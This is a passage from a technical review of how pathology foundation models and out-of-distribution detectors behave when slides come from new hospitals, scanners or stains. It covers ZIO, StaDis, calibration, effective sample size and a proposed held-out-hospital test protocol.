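Accuracy in predicting the centre was between 93% and 99% for all ten models, compared with 25% for always guessing the largest centre. The true figures may be somewhat lower. Ten patches came from each slide, and de Jong and colleagues do not mention keeping them together during cross-validation. If patches from the same slide were split between training and test sets, a classifier could have identified some centres by recognising the slide.

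The robustness index in the last column compares what surrounds each patch in feature space. For every patch, it looks at the 50 patches with the most similar features:

R = (neighbours with the same cancer type) / (neighbours from the same centre)

Only Virchow2 had an index above 1, and 1 is a low standard. The five cancer types and the five centres have the same spread of sizes in this dataset, so features made of random numbers would also have an index of about 1.

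The centre affected predictions too. When a nearest-neighbour classifier using Phikon-v2 chose the wrong cancer type, the closest patches of that type came from the same centre as the test patch in more than 95% of cases. The figure would have been about 20% if the features had contained no information about the centre.

Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison to 20 models in *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology*. As *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) summarises their results, robustness ranged from 0.463 to 0.877 and no model was fully robust. Models with more training data tended to be more robust (correlation 0.692). Normalising the stain and then correcting the features for differences between centres did not eliminate the loss of performance. Simple classifiers could identify the medical centre that supplied most patches from every model's features, both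 on Camelyon's lymph-node slides and on two other collections, according to a figure from this work reproduced in HealthCapital's *A benchmark for trustworthy clinical AI*.

A medical centre differs from others in its patients, its staining and its scanner, and these studies cannot separate the three. Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues (2025), in *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive*, isolated the scanner by digitising 323 lung cancer specimens on six devices each. They trained classifiers on the features of five foundation models to predict whether a tumour had a mutation in the EGFR gene, which guides treatment. They then measured how much the classifier's output for one specimen varied between scanners:

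variation = average over specimens of (standard deviation of the six outputs / |mean of the six outputs|)

A value of 0 would mean perfect agreement. The five models had values from 0.324 to 0.450, so the outputs for one specimen typically spread by about a third or more of their average. Because the measure divides by that average, it exaggerates disagreement for specimens whose average output is close to zero. But the tissue was the same each time, so the variation must come from the scanning.

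### Why the same information can help a detector and harm a classifier

Site information harms a classifier when it affects the features the classifier uses for diagnosis. According to *Atlas 2* (2026), performance can fall substantially when labels correlate with traces of the scanner or laboratory. De Jong and colleagues doubt that anyone can remove these traces cleanly afterwards, because patients differ between centres and the directions that encode the centre probably overlap with those that encode disease.

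A detector can use those traces, but it may respond most strongly to the changes that matter least. Suppose a foundation model has only two features. The first measures evidence of tumour and averages 0 in normal tissue and 4 in tumour. The classifier predicts tumour when this feature is above 2. The second measures colour and averages 0 in both classes. Both features have a standard deviation of 1 within each class, and the detector uses the squared distance to the nearer class average.

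For familiar normal tissue, that distance is about 2 on average. If a new hospital's stain adds 3 to the colour feature, it rises to about 11 and the detector raises an alarm, although every label stays the same. If the stain adds 3 to the tumour feature instead, the classifier mislabels 84% of normal patches as tumour. But those patches now lie close to the tumour average, so their distance rises only to about 2.3 and most of them escape. (The genuine tumour patches move away from both averages, so the detector flags them although their labels are right.)

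Carloni and colleagues found that the scanner can affect a classifier's outputs even when its effect on the model's features is hard to see. They plotted the average features of each slide in two dimensions, and slides clustered by scanner for four of the five models. UNI was the exception, yet its classifier's outputs varied more between scanners than those of Phikon's classifier (0.401 against 0.389).

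They also proposed a way to reduce the problem, called ScanGen. It passes the features through a small extra network and adds a penalty during training:

penalty = (1 − α) × d(same specimen, different scanners)² + α × max(0, r − d(different specimens, same scanner))²

Here *d* is the distance between two sets of features, *r* is a target distance, and α sets the balance between the two terms. The first term pulls scans of the same specimen together, and the second pushes different specimens apart. Variation between scanners fell for all five models, by 8% to 69%, and the AUROC for predicting the mutation rose slightly for each. Training on only three scanner types still reduced the variation across all six by 27%, so the benefit extended to scanners not used in training.

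This extra network is designed to reduce evidence of the scanner, so a detector placed after it would have less evidence that a scanner is new. A detector placed before it would keep that evidence but flag scanners that the classifier now handles better. The same choice arises with *Low-Rank Adaptations for increased Generalization in Foundation Model features*, which adjusts the foundation model itself so that its features carry fewer signs of the dataset. If foundation models continue to become more robust as they grow, detectors that rely on their features may gradually become worse at detecting slides from new hospitals.

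### Have foundation models replaced reconstruction?

Before pathology foundation models were common, many detectors for tissue images tried to reconstruct the image and measured the error. *Quantitative benchmarking of anomaly detection methods in digital pathology images* explains that autoencoders gave disappointing results because their reconstructions were often blurry, and because pixel-by-pixel errors were too sensitive to edges and background and missed meaningful differences in the tissue.

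Linmans and others used diffusion models in *Diffusion models for out-of-distribution detection in digital pathology* (2024) because these models produce sharper images. Their detector, AnoDDPM, measures how much a patch changes after the model adds noise and removes it. Removing noise normally takes many small steps, which would be slow for a slide with thousands of patches, so they used faster sampling. They also used the detector in a benchmark of methods that need no labelled examples of unfamiliar tissue.

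Pocevičiūtė and colleagues (2025) then asked in a paper's title whether foundation models "bring the end to reconstruction-based approaches". Their most relevant finding for a new hospital, as Kahya and colleagues report it, is that existing detectors in pathology do not generalise well to data from external cohorts. Kahya and colleagues also list the study among those that used relatively easy comparisons, such as prostate cancer against healthy colon, so the poor results on external cohorts are a warning that detectors may fail even when tissue differences are not subtle.

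A detector can fail on an external cohort by flagging ordinary tissue because the stain is new, or by no longer separating ordinary from unusual tissue. The first would be useful to a laboratory that wants to detect new stains, but the second is a problem whatever the laboratory's aim. Reconstruction-based detectors seem prone to the first failure. A model that has learned to reconstruct one laboratory's pinks and purples will probably shift another laboratory's colours towards them, which increases the error at every pixel.

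The two approaches can also be combined. *Reliable Benchmarking of Artifact Detection in Computational Pathology* (2026) rebuilds a published detector that uses PixCell-1024, a foundation model that generates pathology images, to remove the noise. A small set of extra weights adapts PixCell to clean tissue, and a high error at a pixel suggests an artefact such as a fold. The original code was unavailable and the published description was ambiguous on three points, so the study trained five versions to cover the plausible readings. It notes that a model trained on 2,185 distinct clean patches represents clean tissue less well than one trained on 63,000. Pretraining therefore doesn't remove the need for a large and varied set of familiar patches.

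### How ZIO compares a slide with a diagnosis

Some foundation models learn from images paired with written reports, so that a picture of a tumour and a sentence describing it have similar features. Kahya and colleagues built their detector, ZIO, on two of these. TITAN produces one list of features for a whole slide, and CONCH produces one for each patch. With TITAN, ZIO works as follows:

1. For each familiar diagnosis, insert its name and synonyms into standard sentences such as "the pathology image shows lung adenocarcinoma". Average the features of these sentences to get a text prototype, w_text.
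2. Take one slide with that diagnosis and use its features as an image prototype, w_image.
3. Average the two prototypes and scale the result to length 1:

   w = norm(½ w_image + ½ w_text)

4. Compute the cosine similarity between a new slide's features *z* and the combined prototype of each diagnosis. The familiarity score is the largest of these similarities:

   familiarity = max over diagnoses c of (z · w_c)

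5. Flag the slide if the score is below a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar slides.

The method needs no training beyond the foundation model. Its formula resembles that of the maximum-logit detector, but uses a prototype in place of each class's learned weights.

The main test used the two common types of lung cancer as familiar diagnoses, with slides from the Clinical Proteomic Tumor Analysis Consortium (CPTAC). The unfamiliar slides came from CPTAC, TCGA and PLCO, a US cancer screening trial. Kahya and colleagues treated brain and uterine tumours as far-OOD. They treated breast, colon and pancreatic cancers as near-OOD because these form glands like those of lung adenocarcinoma. The table gives AUROCs, averaged over 30 random choices of slide wherever the method used an image prototype. Their threshold rule treats ID slides as the positives for FPR95, so the last column is the share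 of unfamiliar slides that ZIO accepted.

| Unfamiliar slides | Text only | One slide only | ZIO | FPR95, ZIO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immunohistochemistry, PLCO | 1.000 | 0.971 | 1.000 | 0.1% |
| Brain tumour, CPTAC | 0.973 | 0.968 | 0.989 | 4.9% |
| Uterine cancer, CPTAC | 0.879 | 0.902 | 0.937 | 37.7% |
| Colon cancer, CPTAC | 0.968 | 0.971 | 0.987 | 6.4% |
| Pancreatic cancer, CPTAC | 0.910 | 0.940 | 0.966 | 18.9% |
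| Breast cancer, CPTAC | 0.911 | 0.914 | 0.951 | 25.1% |
| Breast cancer, TCGA | 0.912 | 0.929 | 0.955 | 22.6% |
| Breast cancer, PLCO | 0.905 | 0.929 | 0.957 | 27.0% |

These are strong results for unseen tissue, although ZIO accepted about a quarter of the breast cancers as lung cancer. The near and far categories did not predict difficulty well, since uterine cancer was harder to detect than colon cancer. In a separate test on rare types of lung cancer, ZIO had an AUROC of 0.870, compared with 0.797 for the best rival detector shown.

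Averaging also makes the method less dependent on which slide supplies the image prototype. For pancreatic cancer, the standard deviation of AUROC across the 30 choices of slide was 7.2 percentage points with the slide alone and 2.2 with the average.

ZIO had a higher average AUROC than any of the 40 detectors that Kahya and colleagues compared it with. Those detectors used the same foundation features, but only after a ResNet-18 trained to tell the two lung cancers apart had processed them. For detecting pancreatic cancer, softmax confidence and nearest neighbours each had an AUROC of 0.809, and the Mahalanobis distance had 0.911. Comparing slides directly in the foundation model's features, using a single slide per diagnosis, gave a higher AUROC of 0.940. The ResNet-18 had probably discarded information that was irrelevant to the two lung cancers but useful for recognising a third cancer.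 Developers who add a detector to a foundation model should at least try it on the original features.

The version for CONCH scores single patches. It builds each image prototype from the ten patches that best match the text, and it scores a new slide by the ten patches that best match each diagnosis. This avoids diluting a small tumour with surrounding tissue, but an unfamiliar slide can be accepted if just ten of its patches resemble a diagnosis. On CPTAC colon cancers, the patch version had an AUROC of 0.812, compared with 0.987 for the slide version, and it accepted 80% of the unfamiliar slides.

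### ZIO and a change of stain

Separating H&E from immunohistochemistry tests whether a method can detect a different dye, not whether it can detect H&E from another laboratory. Kahya and colleagues also ran the comparison in reverse, with immunohistochemistry as the familiar stain and H&E slides of brain tumours as the unfamiliar ones. ZIO had AUROCs of 0.996 or higher. Text alone had an AUROC of only 0.147 on the largest set of brain tumours, which means that the H&E slides usually matched the written diagnoses better than the familiar slides did. The organ probably changed along with the dye, so the difference in stain may not fully explain these results.

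The breast cancer results suggest that ZIO would often fail to flag slides from a new laboratory. All the familiar slides came from CPTAC. If ZIO's scores depended strongly on a slide's source, breast cancers from TCGA and PLCO should have been clearly easier to flag than those from CPTAC, but the three AUROCs differ by only 0.006. This evidence is indirect, because each collection pools slides from several sources. It does fit the method, since half of each prototype comes from sentences about a diagnosis, which contain nothing about a hospital's eosin or scanner.

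Kahya and colleagues had slides of the same two lung cancers from CPTAC, TCGA and PLCO, so they could have tested directly whether ZIO separated the slides by source, but they report no such comparison.

### Measuring stability under a small change

Zhang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *StaDis*, use a different property of the features. Their detector alters an image slightly, runs both versions through the network, and measures the gap between their features:

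stability distance = distance between h(original image) and h(altered image)

Such a score is based on the idea that a network should represent familiar tissue consistently, while its features for unfamiliar tissue may shift under a small change. The method needs no retraining and works with any network. In 38 experiments on unusual tissue, rare cases and frozen sections, StaDis had the best result in 23 and the second best in 10. With CONCH as the network, it improved the AUROC for patches of unusual tissue by 7.91%. StaDis was not among the 40 detectors in the ZIO comparison, so nobody can yet rank the two.

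Frozen sections are the closest of these tests to a change of laboratory. Staff freeze the tissue instead of embedding it in wax, usually because a surgeon needs an answer during the operation. Freezing distorts cells in characteristic ways, so the images differ in more than colour. One hospital can produce both kinds of slide. For a new scanner, the result would depend largely on the alteration. If a foundation model had learned to ignore changes of colour, its features would be stable for slides from any scanner, and the stability distance would stay low.

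### Two hospitals, one loss of accuracy

Two 2026 studies applied foundation models to held-out hospitals in Camelyon17-WILDS, a five-hospital lymph node benchmark. Neither reports an AUROC for detecting single patches from a new hospital, but together they show why detecting a new hospital and detecting a failure need separate measurements.

Guan and Zhou (2026), in *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, monitored PathGen-CLIP, which labels a patch by comparing it with a short written description of tumour and one of normal tissue. They used patches from the three training hospitals as the reference, then drew 20 batches of 5,000 patches from each of the other two hospitals. For each batch, they measured how far the features had moved from the reference and how well the model still separated tumour from normal tissue.

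| | Fourth hospital | Fifth hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis shift, relative to familiar batches | about 130 times | about 270 times |
| Change in AUROC for tumour | about −0.25 | +0.03 to +0.06 |
| Change in average confidence index | −0.05 to −0.06 | +0.09 to +0.12 |

Every measure of the input detected both hospitals. One measure was the AUROC of a simple classifier trained to separate new patches from reference patches. This AUROC should be near 0.5 for two batches of familiar patches, and it roughly doubled, so the separation was almost perfect. But the classifier learned from examples of the new hospital, which a detector would not have in advance.

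The model lost much of its performance under the smaller shift but none under the larger one. The networks that Koh and colleagues trained from scratch had shown the opposite pattern, performing much worse at the fifth hospital than at the fourth. Whether a new hospital lowers performance therefore depends on the model as well as the slides, so no score computed from the slides alone can determine it.

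Guan and Zhou therefore recommend monitoring confidence as well. Their index is the average distance of the tumour probability *p* from one half, doubled so that it runs from 0 to 1:

confidence index = 2 × average of |p − 0.5|

The index fell at the hospital where performance fell and rose at the other. This result covers only two hospitals, and the 40 batches are not independent tests, because each hospital's 20 batches must share patches and all come from the same ten slides. Each batch also contained equal numbers of tumour and normal patches, which requires labels. In a clinic, a week with fewer metastases could change the average confidence without changing accuracy.

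### Why good calibration is not detection

Zheng and colleagues used features from Phikon and trained a Gaussian process, a classifier that judges a patch by its similarity to labelled training patches. They considered many plausible versions of the classifier and averaged the predictions, drawing the versions with a method called Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. At the fifth hospital, this did far better than three alternatives, two of which used the same Phikon features:

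| Classifier | Accuracy | Calibration error | Tumour patches missed | AUROC for tumour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, sampled | 97.3% | 0.021 | 3.1% | 0.992 |
| Gaussian process, faster approximation | 84.8% | 0.173 | 30.4% | 0.994 |
| Small neural network on Phikon features | 81.1% | 0.189 | 37.7% | 0.956 |
| U-Net trained on pixels | 81.7% | 0.092 | 21.7% | 0.893 |

The calibration error sorts patches into 15 groups by predicted probability. Within each group, it compares the average prediction with how often the prediction came true, then averages the differences:

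calibration error = sum over groups of (share of patches in the group) × |observed frequency − average predicted probability|

A value of 0.021 means the probabilities were off by about two percentage points on average. This helps a pathologist decide how much to trust a label, but it does not show whether the classifier can recognise an unfamiliar slide. If a classifier is 97% confident and 97% accurate at both the old hospital and the new one, it is perfectly calibrated at both. But because its confidence is identical at both, using that confidence to detect slides from the new hospital gives an AUROC of 0.5. The 0.992 in the table measures how well the classifier separates tumour from normal tissue, not how well it detects unfamiliar slides.

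A Gaussian process does contain a quantity that could serve as a detector. Zheng and colleagues define the similarity of two patches as

k(x, x′) = e^(−‖x − x′‖² / 2l²)

where *l* is roughly the median distance between training patches. Two patches at that distance have a similarity of 0.61, and two patches twice as far apart have 0.14. The classifier's uncertainty about a new patch, given 200 selected training patches, is

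v(x) = 1 − k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ k(x)

Here k(x) lists the new patch's similarities to the selected patches, and K holds the selected patches' similarities to each other. When the new patch is far from all of the selected patches, k(x) shrinks towards zero and v(x) rises towards 1, so the score behaves like a distance from the training features. Zheng and colleagues use it to compute probabilities but do not test whether it separates patches by hospital.

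Their comparison also shows a limit of any detector that uses only the foundation model's features. Three of the classifiers received the same features for each patch, so such a detector would give the same warning for all three. The warning would have been useful for the two that missed over 30% of tumour patches but mostly unnecessary for the one that missed 3.1%.

The faster Gaussian process ranked patches slightly better than the sampled one, with an AUROC of 0.994, but missed ten times as many tumour patches. It missed 30.4% of them, which accounts for its entire error rate of 15.2% because half the test patches contain tumour. The change of hospital apparently shifted the outputs towards "normal" without changing their order, much as in the two-feature example but in the opposite direction. A different threshold would have fixed most of the errors, but choosing it requires some labelled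 slides from the new hospital.

Confidence would have been a poor warning of the small neural network's errors. Its negative log-likelihood, the average of −log(probability given to the correct class), was 1.402. The value for a correct prediction is at most 0.69, so the wrong predictions must have averaged at least 4.4. This means that when the network was wrong, it typically gave the correct class a probability of about 1% or less. A monitor that relies on drops in confidence, as Guan and Zhou's does, could easily miss such a failure.

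### Has the foundation model already seen the new hospital?

A hospital used to count as "unseen" if its slides were absent from the classifier's training data. With a foundation model, its slides may still have been in the pretraining data, often contributed years earlier through a public archive. *Benchmarking foundation models as feature extractors for weakly supervised computational pathology* raises this data leakage concern and tests models only on collections that do not overlap with their training data.

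The Camelyon17 studies differ in how clearly they address what their networks were trained on. Guan and Zhou state that PathGen-CLIP never trained on Camelyon17. All five hospitals were therefore new to the network, and three counted as familiar only because the monitoring method used them as its reference. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that Phikon was trained on outside images and do not offer their result as a standard leaderboard entry. Part of Phikon's advantage over networks trained only on three hospitals may come from the variety of those images.

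*Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification* argues that the features of foundation models should work better on slides from a new laboratory, scanner or staining protocol, because the pretraining collections cover many of each. But the paper also cites an independent benchmark in which performance still varied appreciably between sites.

Overlap between the pretraining data and the test hospitals could make a detector look better or worse than it is. A detector that measures distances between features might score better, because a network trained on a hospital's slides may have learned to represent the characteristics that distinguish them from other slides. It might do worse at a hospital that contributed nothing to pretraining. A detector built on a generative model such as PixCell might score worse on the overlapping hospital, because a model that has already learned to generate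 that hospital's slides may reconstruct them accurately. The low error would then make the slides look familiar even if the classifier had never trained on them.

The same applies to stains. *Semi-supervised learning for automated perineural invasion detection* describes Virchow2 as pretrained on 3.1 million slides that include both H&E and immunohistochemistry. An antibody-stained slide is out-of-distribution for a classifier trained on Virchow2 features from H&E slides alone, but the network that supplies those features was pretrained on both stains. A detector that uses the features to separate the two stains perfectly may do much worse on a stain that was missing from the pretraining slides.

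## What would a sound test of unseen-stain and unseen-site detection need?

Most of the evidence on how detectors behave at new hospitals comes from one or two hospitals, so it is unclear why a detector's scores changed there and whether they would change the same way at the next hospital. More patches from the same hospitals would not help with either problem. Researchers need images that differ in one respect at a time to find the cause, and images from many hospitals to predict how scores will change at a new one.

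### Why a score at a new hospital has no single cause

A new hospital differs from the training hospitals in several ways at once. If a detector's average unfamiliarity score is 3.5 points higher there, the simplest account is a sum:

change in score = scanner + stain + tissue handling + patients + disease mix

One number cannot determine five unknowns. A detector that responds only to advanced cancer could produce the same 3.5 points as one that responds to scanner differences. But it would miss a new scanner at a hospital whose patients had not changed.

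The parts may not even add up. In this invented example, two laboratories stain the same tissue and each stained slide goes through two scanners:

| Average unfamiliarity score | Familiar scanner | New scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar stain | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| New stain | 1.5 | 4.5 |

The new scanner alone adds 2.0 and the new stain alone adds 0.5, but together they add 3.5. The extra 1.0 appears only when both change, which could happen if the scanner's sensor exaggerated the new laboratory's shade of eosin. An ordinary comparison between hospitals fills only the top-left and bottom-right cells.

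Colour measurements cannot separate the causes either, because scanner and stain affect the same quantities. In *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation*, Schoenpflug, van den Berg and colleagues (2026) measured the difference between the two dyes' colours as an angle. This angle varied more across scanners (a standard deviation of 3.7°) than across staining recipes (1.9°), but the strength of the haematoxylin varied more across recipes.

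### Changing only the scanner

The scanner is the easiest source of shift to isolate, because the same glass slide can be scanned on several machines. Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models*, did this with breast cancer slides from 384 patients at one Stockholm hospital, using five scanners. They resized all the images to the same number of microns per pixel, and they did not filter out blurred tiles, because the filter would have discarded different tissue on different scanners. A detector test needs the same precautions so that its two groups of images show the same tissue.

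Two of the five scanners are separate machines of the same model, and their images look identical to the eye. If one of them is the familiar scanner, a detector should flag the other much less often than the remaining three. Flagging it just as often would suggest a fault in the test. Thiringer and colleagues examined features and classifiers, not detectors, so anyone with access to their in-house collection could still run this check.

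Ryu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *SCORPION*, released a smaller public set of 480 tissue regions from 48 slides, with each region scanned on five machines. When they pooled the patches by scanner, the average colours overlapped heavily. But when they compared each patch with the same region on a reference scanner, the mean and spread of red, green and blue clearly separated all but one of the other scanners.

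Ryu and colleagues conclude that paired analysis is superior, which is right for measuring whether a classifier gives consistent answers. But a detector in a clinic can't compare an image with a second scan of the same tissue. If scores vary between regions with a standard deviation of 1, and a new scanner raises each region's score by an average of 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the score rises for 99.9% of regions but the AUROC is only 0.58. A detector test should therefore use paired scans to make the tissue identical in both groups, then compute the usual AUROC over all ID and OOD images.

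Paired images are also useful for training. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) describes SPECTRA, a method that fine-tunes foundation models on matched tiles from several scanners and stains. Any scanner used in this tuning no longer counts as unseen, and neither does a hospital whose slides were in the pretraining data.

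### Changing only the stain

A section of tissue can take only one H&E stain, so varying the stain requires neighbouring sections. For the PLISM dataset, Ochi and colleagues took sections from one block holding 46 kinds of tissue, stained them under 13 conditions, and digitised every section with seven slide scanners. The dataset therefore includes all 91 combinations of stain and scanner, so researchers can fill in every cell of a table like the one above.

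The matching between stains is loose. After alignment, corresponding points on neighbouring sections were typically 43 microns apart, and a patch is only about 113 microns wide. There is also only one slide per staining condition. If one section were thicker than the rest, its darker nuclei would look like an effect of the stain, and the 3,417 aligned positions would not help separate the two effects.

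*Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* comes closer to reproducing the differences between real hospitals. The researchers cut neighbouring sections from 14 soft-tissue tumours, each of a different type, and sent one section of each tumour to each of 30 British hospital laboratories for routine H&E staining. They scanned the returned slides on three machines. A companion set has eight cases of each tumour type, all stained at one hospital and scanned on the same three machines, so only the scanner varies.

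| Collection | Tissue | Staining | Scanners | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ochi and colleagues, slide scanners only | 46 kinds, one hospital | 13 recipes, one laboratory | 7 | 310,947 patches |
| *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, main set | 14 patients | 30 laboratories | 3 | 1,243 whole slides |
| The same study, scanner set | 112 cases | One laboratory | 3 | 335 whole slides |
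| Thiringer and colleagues | 384 patients | One hospital | 5 | 1,920 whole slides |
| Ryu and colleagues | 48 slides | Not varied | 5 | 2,400 patches |

None of these collections isolates the effect of fixation. The 30 laboratories received sections that were already fixed, embedded and cut. Tissue can be fixed only once, so a controlled experiment would require dividing each fresh specimen and sending the pieces to different hospitals for fixation.

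### Simulating a stain

Software can change the stain without changing a single cell. The protocol of Schoenpflug and colleagues first converts the brightness *I* of each pixel, relative to the brightness I₀ of blank glass, into optical density, which measures how much light the tissue absorbs. It then splits the density into contributions from the two dyes and a remainder:

OD = −log(I / I₀)

OD ≈ i_H s_H + i_E s_E + i_R s_R

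Here s_H and s_E are the colours of haematoxylin and eosin, i_H and i_E are their amounts, and the last term is whatever the dyes do not explain. The protocol has three steps:

1. Choose target stains from a library. Schoenpflug and colleagues built theirs from PLISM and picked the weakest and strongest staining, and the most and least similar pair of dye colours.
2. Measure the dye colours and amounts on every test slide.
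3. Replace the amounts or the colours with the target values, rebuild the image, and run the classifier on it.

One study used simulated stains to test 306 classifiers that predict a DNA repair defect in colorectal cancer, using slides from 738 patients. The gap between a classifier's best and worst AUROC across the original and four simulated stains ranged from 0.007 to 0.079. The stain library used for the simulation did not cover the full range that real laboratories produce. The largest angle between dye colours was 15.9° in the chosen targets and 23.6° on the test slides.

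The protocol tests classifiers, but researchers could run a detector on the same images. However, the detector might flag the processing instead of the stain, because rebuilding an image shrinks the unexplained remainder to a hundredth of its size, which no laboratory's staining would do. To rule this out, researchers can rebuild each familiar slide with its own dye colours and amounts, and use the rebuilt images as the ID images.

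### Matching cases from different hospitals

Controlled experiments leave out differences in patients and disease, so a test also needs real slides from many hospitals, matched by biological class. PathoROB, the benchmark of Kömen and colleagues, covers 28 biological classes and 34 medical centres. According to BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute involved in the work, one part consists of 94 quartets, each combining two classes with two centres. Within a quartet, every combination of class and centre has the same number of patches, so knowing a patch's class doesn't help predict its centre.

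PathoROB measures the robustness of features, but its balanced design would also suit tests of a detector. If the training data include one centre of a quartet but not the other, a score that only rises with the amount of tumour cannot separate the two. Stain, scanner and patients still change together between centres, so matched cases can complement the controlled experiments but not replace them.

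### How much information is in 100,000 patches?

Patches from one slide are not independent, and neighbouring ones can be nearly identical (*Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, 2026). Features still depend on the slide after stain normalisation, according to *Enabling clinical use of foundation models in histopathology* (2026). Hou and Huang (2026) provide more direct evidence in *One-Slide Calibration of Pathology Foundation Models*. They used other regions to predict how a change of scanner would shift the features of one region. Regions from the same slide helped more than unrelated regions from the same scanner, so patches must share something specific to their slide.

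The design effect, a standard correction from survey statistics, shows what this costs. With *m* patches per slide and a correlation *r* between the scores of two patches from the same slide:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

effective sample size = (number of patches) / (design effect)

With 100 slides, 1,000 patches per slide and *r* = 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 999 × 0.1 = 100.9, so the 100,000 patches estimate the average score about as precisely as 990 independent ones. With only 100 patches per slide, the design effect is 10.9, and the 10,000 patches are equivalent to about 920 independent ones. Using ten times as many patches per slide therefore increases the effective sample size by only about 8%, while doubling the number of slides at a fixed number of patches per slide doubles it.

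The value of 0.1 is only an illustration, and researchers should estimate *r* from their own scores. If *r* were 0.5, the 100,000 patches would be equivalent to about 200 independent ones. The formula also assumes that every slide supplies the same number of patches, and uneven numbers usually reduce the effective sample size further.

When there are few slides, even a small correlation between patches from the same slide greatly reduces the effective sample size. The test hospital in the Camelyon17-WILDS benchmark of Koh and colleagues has 85,054 patches, but they come from only ten slides. If *r* is 0.1, they provide about as much information as 100 independent patches.

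### Why one held-out hospital is not enough

Slides from one hospital resemble each other too, so the same problem returns one level up. Let H be the number of test hospitals, each with S slides of *m* patches. If σ_h², σ_s² and σ_p² are the variances between hospitals, between slides and between patches, the average score has a variance of:

σ_h²/H + σ_s²/(HS) + σ_p²/(HSm)

Adding patches shrinks only the last term, and adding slides shrinks the last two. With one hospital, the first term stays at σ_h² no matter how many slides that hospital supplies. Data from one hospital also can't be used to estimate σ_h², because the usual variance formula divides by H − 1, which is zero. A narrow confidence interval from one hospital therefore applies only to that hospital.

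A simpler calculation shows how little one success proves. If a detector works at a share *q* of all hospitals, it will work at every one of *n* randomly chosen hospitals with probability qⁿ. Values of *q* that make this probability at least 5% remain plausible after *n* successes in a row:

| Hospitals tested, all successfully | Lowest plausible share of hospitals where the detector works |
|---|---|
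| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 59 | 95% |

Real collections rarely contain hospitals chosen at random. Koh and colleagues, for instance, picked their test hospital for its distinctive look.

### A test protocol

A test with several hospitals could proceed as follows:

1. Hold out one hospital. Train the classifier and fit the detector on the others, setting aside some patients from each training hospital.
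2. Choose the detector's settings without any image from the held-out hospital.
3. Set the threshold on some of the set-aside ID slides, for example so that it accepts 95% of them, and do not move it afterwards.
4. Score the held-out hospital's slides and the remaining set-aside ID slides.
5. Repeat with each hospital held out in turn, and report every hospital separately.
6. Report the classifier's accuracy on the same slides.

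Step 2 is difficult for detectors that need OOD examples. One solution is to treat a training hospital as if it were new. With five hospitals A to E and A held out for the final test, researchers could train on C, D and E, tune the detector to recognise B, and then rotate the roles of B to E. The classifier trained on C, D and E can be reused when B is the final test hospital, so this takes 15 classifiers in total, ten trained on three hospitals and five trained on four. Researchers should also train each classifier from several random starting points.

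The threshold in step 3 is uncertain. If it is the 95th lowest score of 100 ID slides, the true false-alarm rate on new slides could easily be between 2% and 11%. The report should therefore give the rate on the remaining ID slides as well as the intended 5%. It should also state which images count as positives for FPR95.

For the intervals in step 5, a bootstrap can imitate having drawn different slides. It draws slides at random with replacement, keeps all the patches of each drawn slide together, and recalculates the AUROC. After a thousand or more repeats, the middle 95% of the values form the interval. If patients have several slides each, the bootstrap should draw patients instead, and all scans of one glass slide should stay together. In the example with 100,000 patches, drawing individual patches would make the interval for an average score about ten times too narrow, since the square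 root of 100.9 is about 10.

Gao, Kwon and Ramirez (2026), in *Distilling Pathology Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification*, followed much of this procedure for classifiers of dividing cells. They used 150 breast cancer cases, 50 from each of three scanners, and held out one scanner at a time. They chose each network's cutoff on validation images from the other two scanners, wrote down their main comparisons before testing them, and resampled whole images in the bootstrap. They did not resample scanners, so their intervals apply only to these three scanners, and they limit their conclusions to this setting.

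### Two control tests

A sound test should include new slides from the training hospitals, which the detector should treat as in-distribution. If the in-distribution images all come from slides the classifier trained on, the detector may score well just by flagging any slide the classifier hasn't seen. A detector that flags 60% of slides from a new hospital is of little use if it also flags 55% of new slides from the training hospitals. The AUROC between two sets of new slides from the same training hospital should be near 0.5. Slides stained some months later are a stricter control, because they show whether the detector mistakes ordinary drift for a new laboratory.

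The other control is a detector that uses only average colour. It calculates the mean and standard deviation of red, green and blue over the tissue on each slide, then measures the Mahalanobis distance between these six numbers and those from the training slides. If it does as well as a detector built on a neural network, the network adds nothing on this test, and the new hospital was probably easy to recognise. Colour would still be a useful cue, since a laboratory could run such a detector with very little computation. The overlap in Ryu and colleagues' unpaired colours suggests that the colour detector would often miss a new scanner when judging single patches.

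Average colour also depends on the tissue, since a patch full of lymphocytes is darker than a patch of fat. Both groups therefore need similar tissue, or the colour detector will succeed by picking up differences in tissue.

### Accuracy beside every detector score

Published results on scanners show why step 6 matters. *Quantifying the Scanner-Induced Domain Gap in Mitosis Detection* (Aubreville, 2021) measured performance by F1, which combines the share of dividing cells found with the share of detections that are right. F1 averaged 0.683 for models trained on the same scanner as the test images and 0.325 for models trained on a single other scanner. A standard measure of distance between image sets did not reflect this loss.

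In *Generalisation of automatic tumour segmentation in histopathological whole-slide images*, changing the scanner barely affected performance. A model outlined tumours on one group of slides scanned by five machines, and its average overlap with the reference outlines stayed between 82.9% and 84.6%. In *Mind the Gap* (2022), every model performed worst on a scanner that had been part of its training. A detector could correctly classify slides from that scanner as familiar and so give no warning of the worst results in the study.

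A sound test has to measure accuracy at the cutoff the clinic would use. Gao and colleagues trained small networks to imitate foundation models. This raised AUROC on the unseen scanner from 0.872 to between 0.879 and 0.894 but hardly changed F1. The networks ranked cells better, but the old cutoff no longer suited their scores. On one scanner, a network labelled 21% of cells as dividing when 35% actually were.

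### How much of this can PatchCamelyon support?

PatchCamelyon's official split cannot test an unseen hospital because both of its hospitals are in the training set. With a new split, researchers could meet some of the requirements, and they could meet more by adding the three Camelyon17 hospitals that PatchCamelyon lacks:

| Requirement | PatchCamelyon alone | With three more Camelyon17 hospitals |
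|---|---|---|
| Hold out each hospital in turn | Two hospitals, using an outside list of which slide came from where | Five hospitals |
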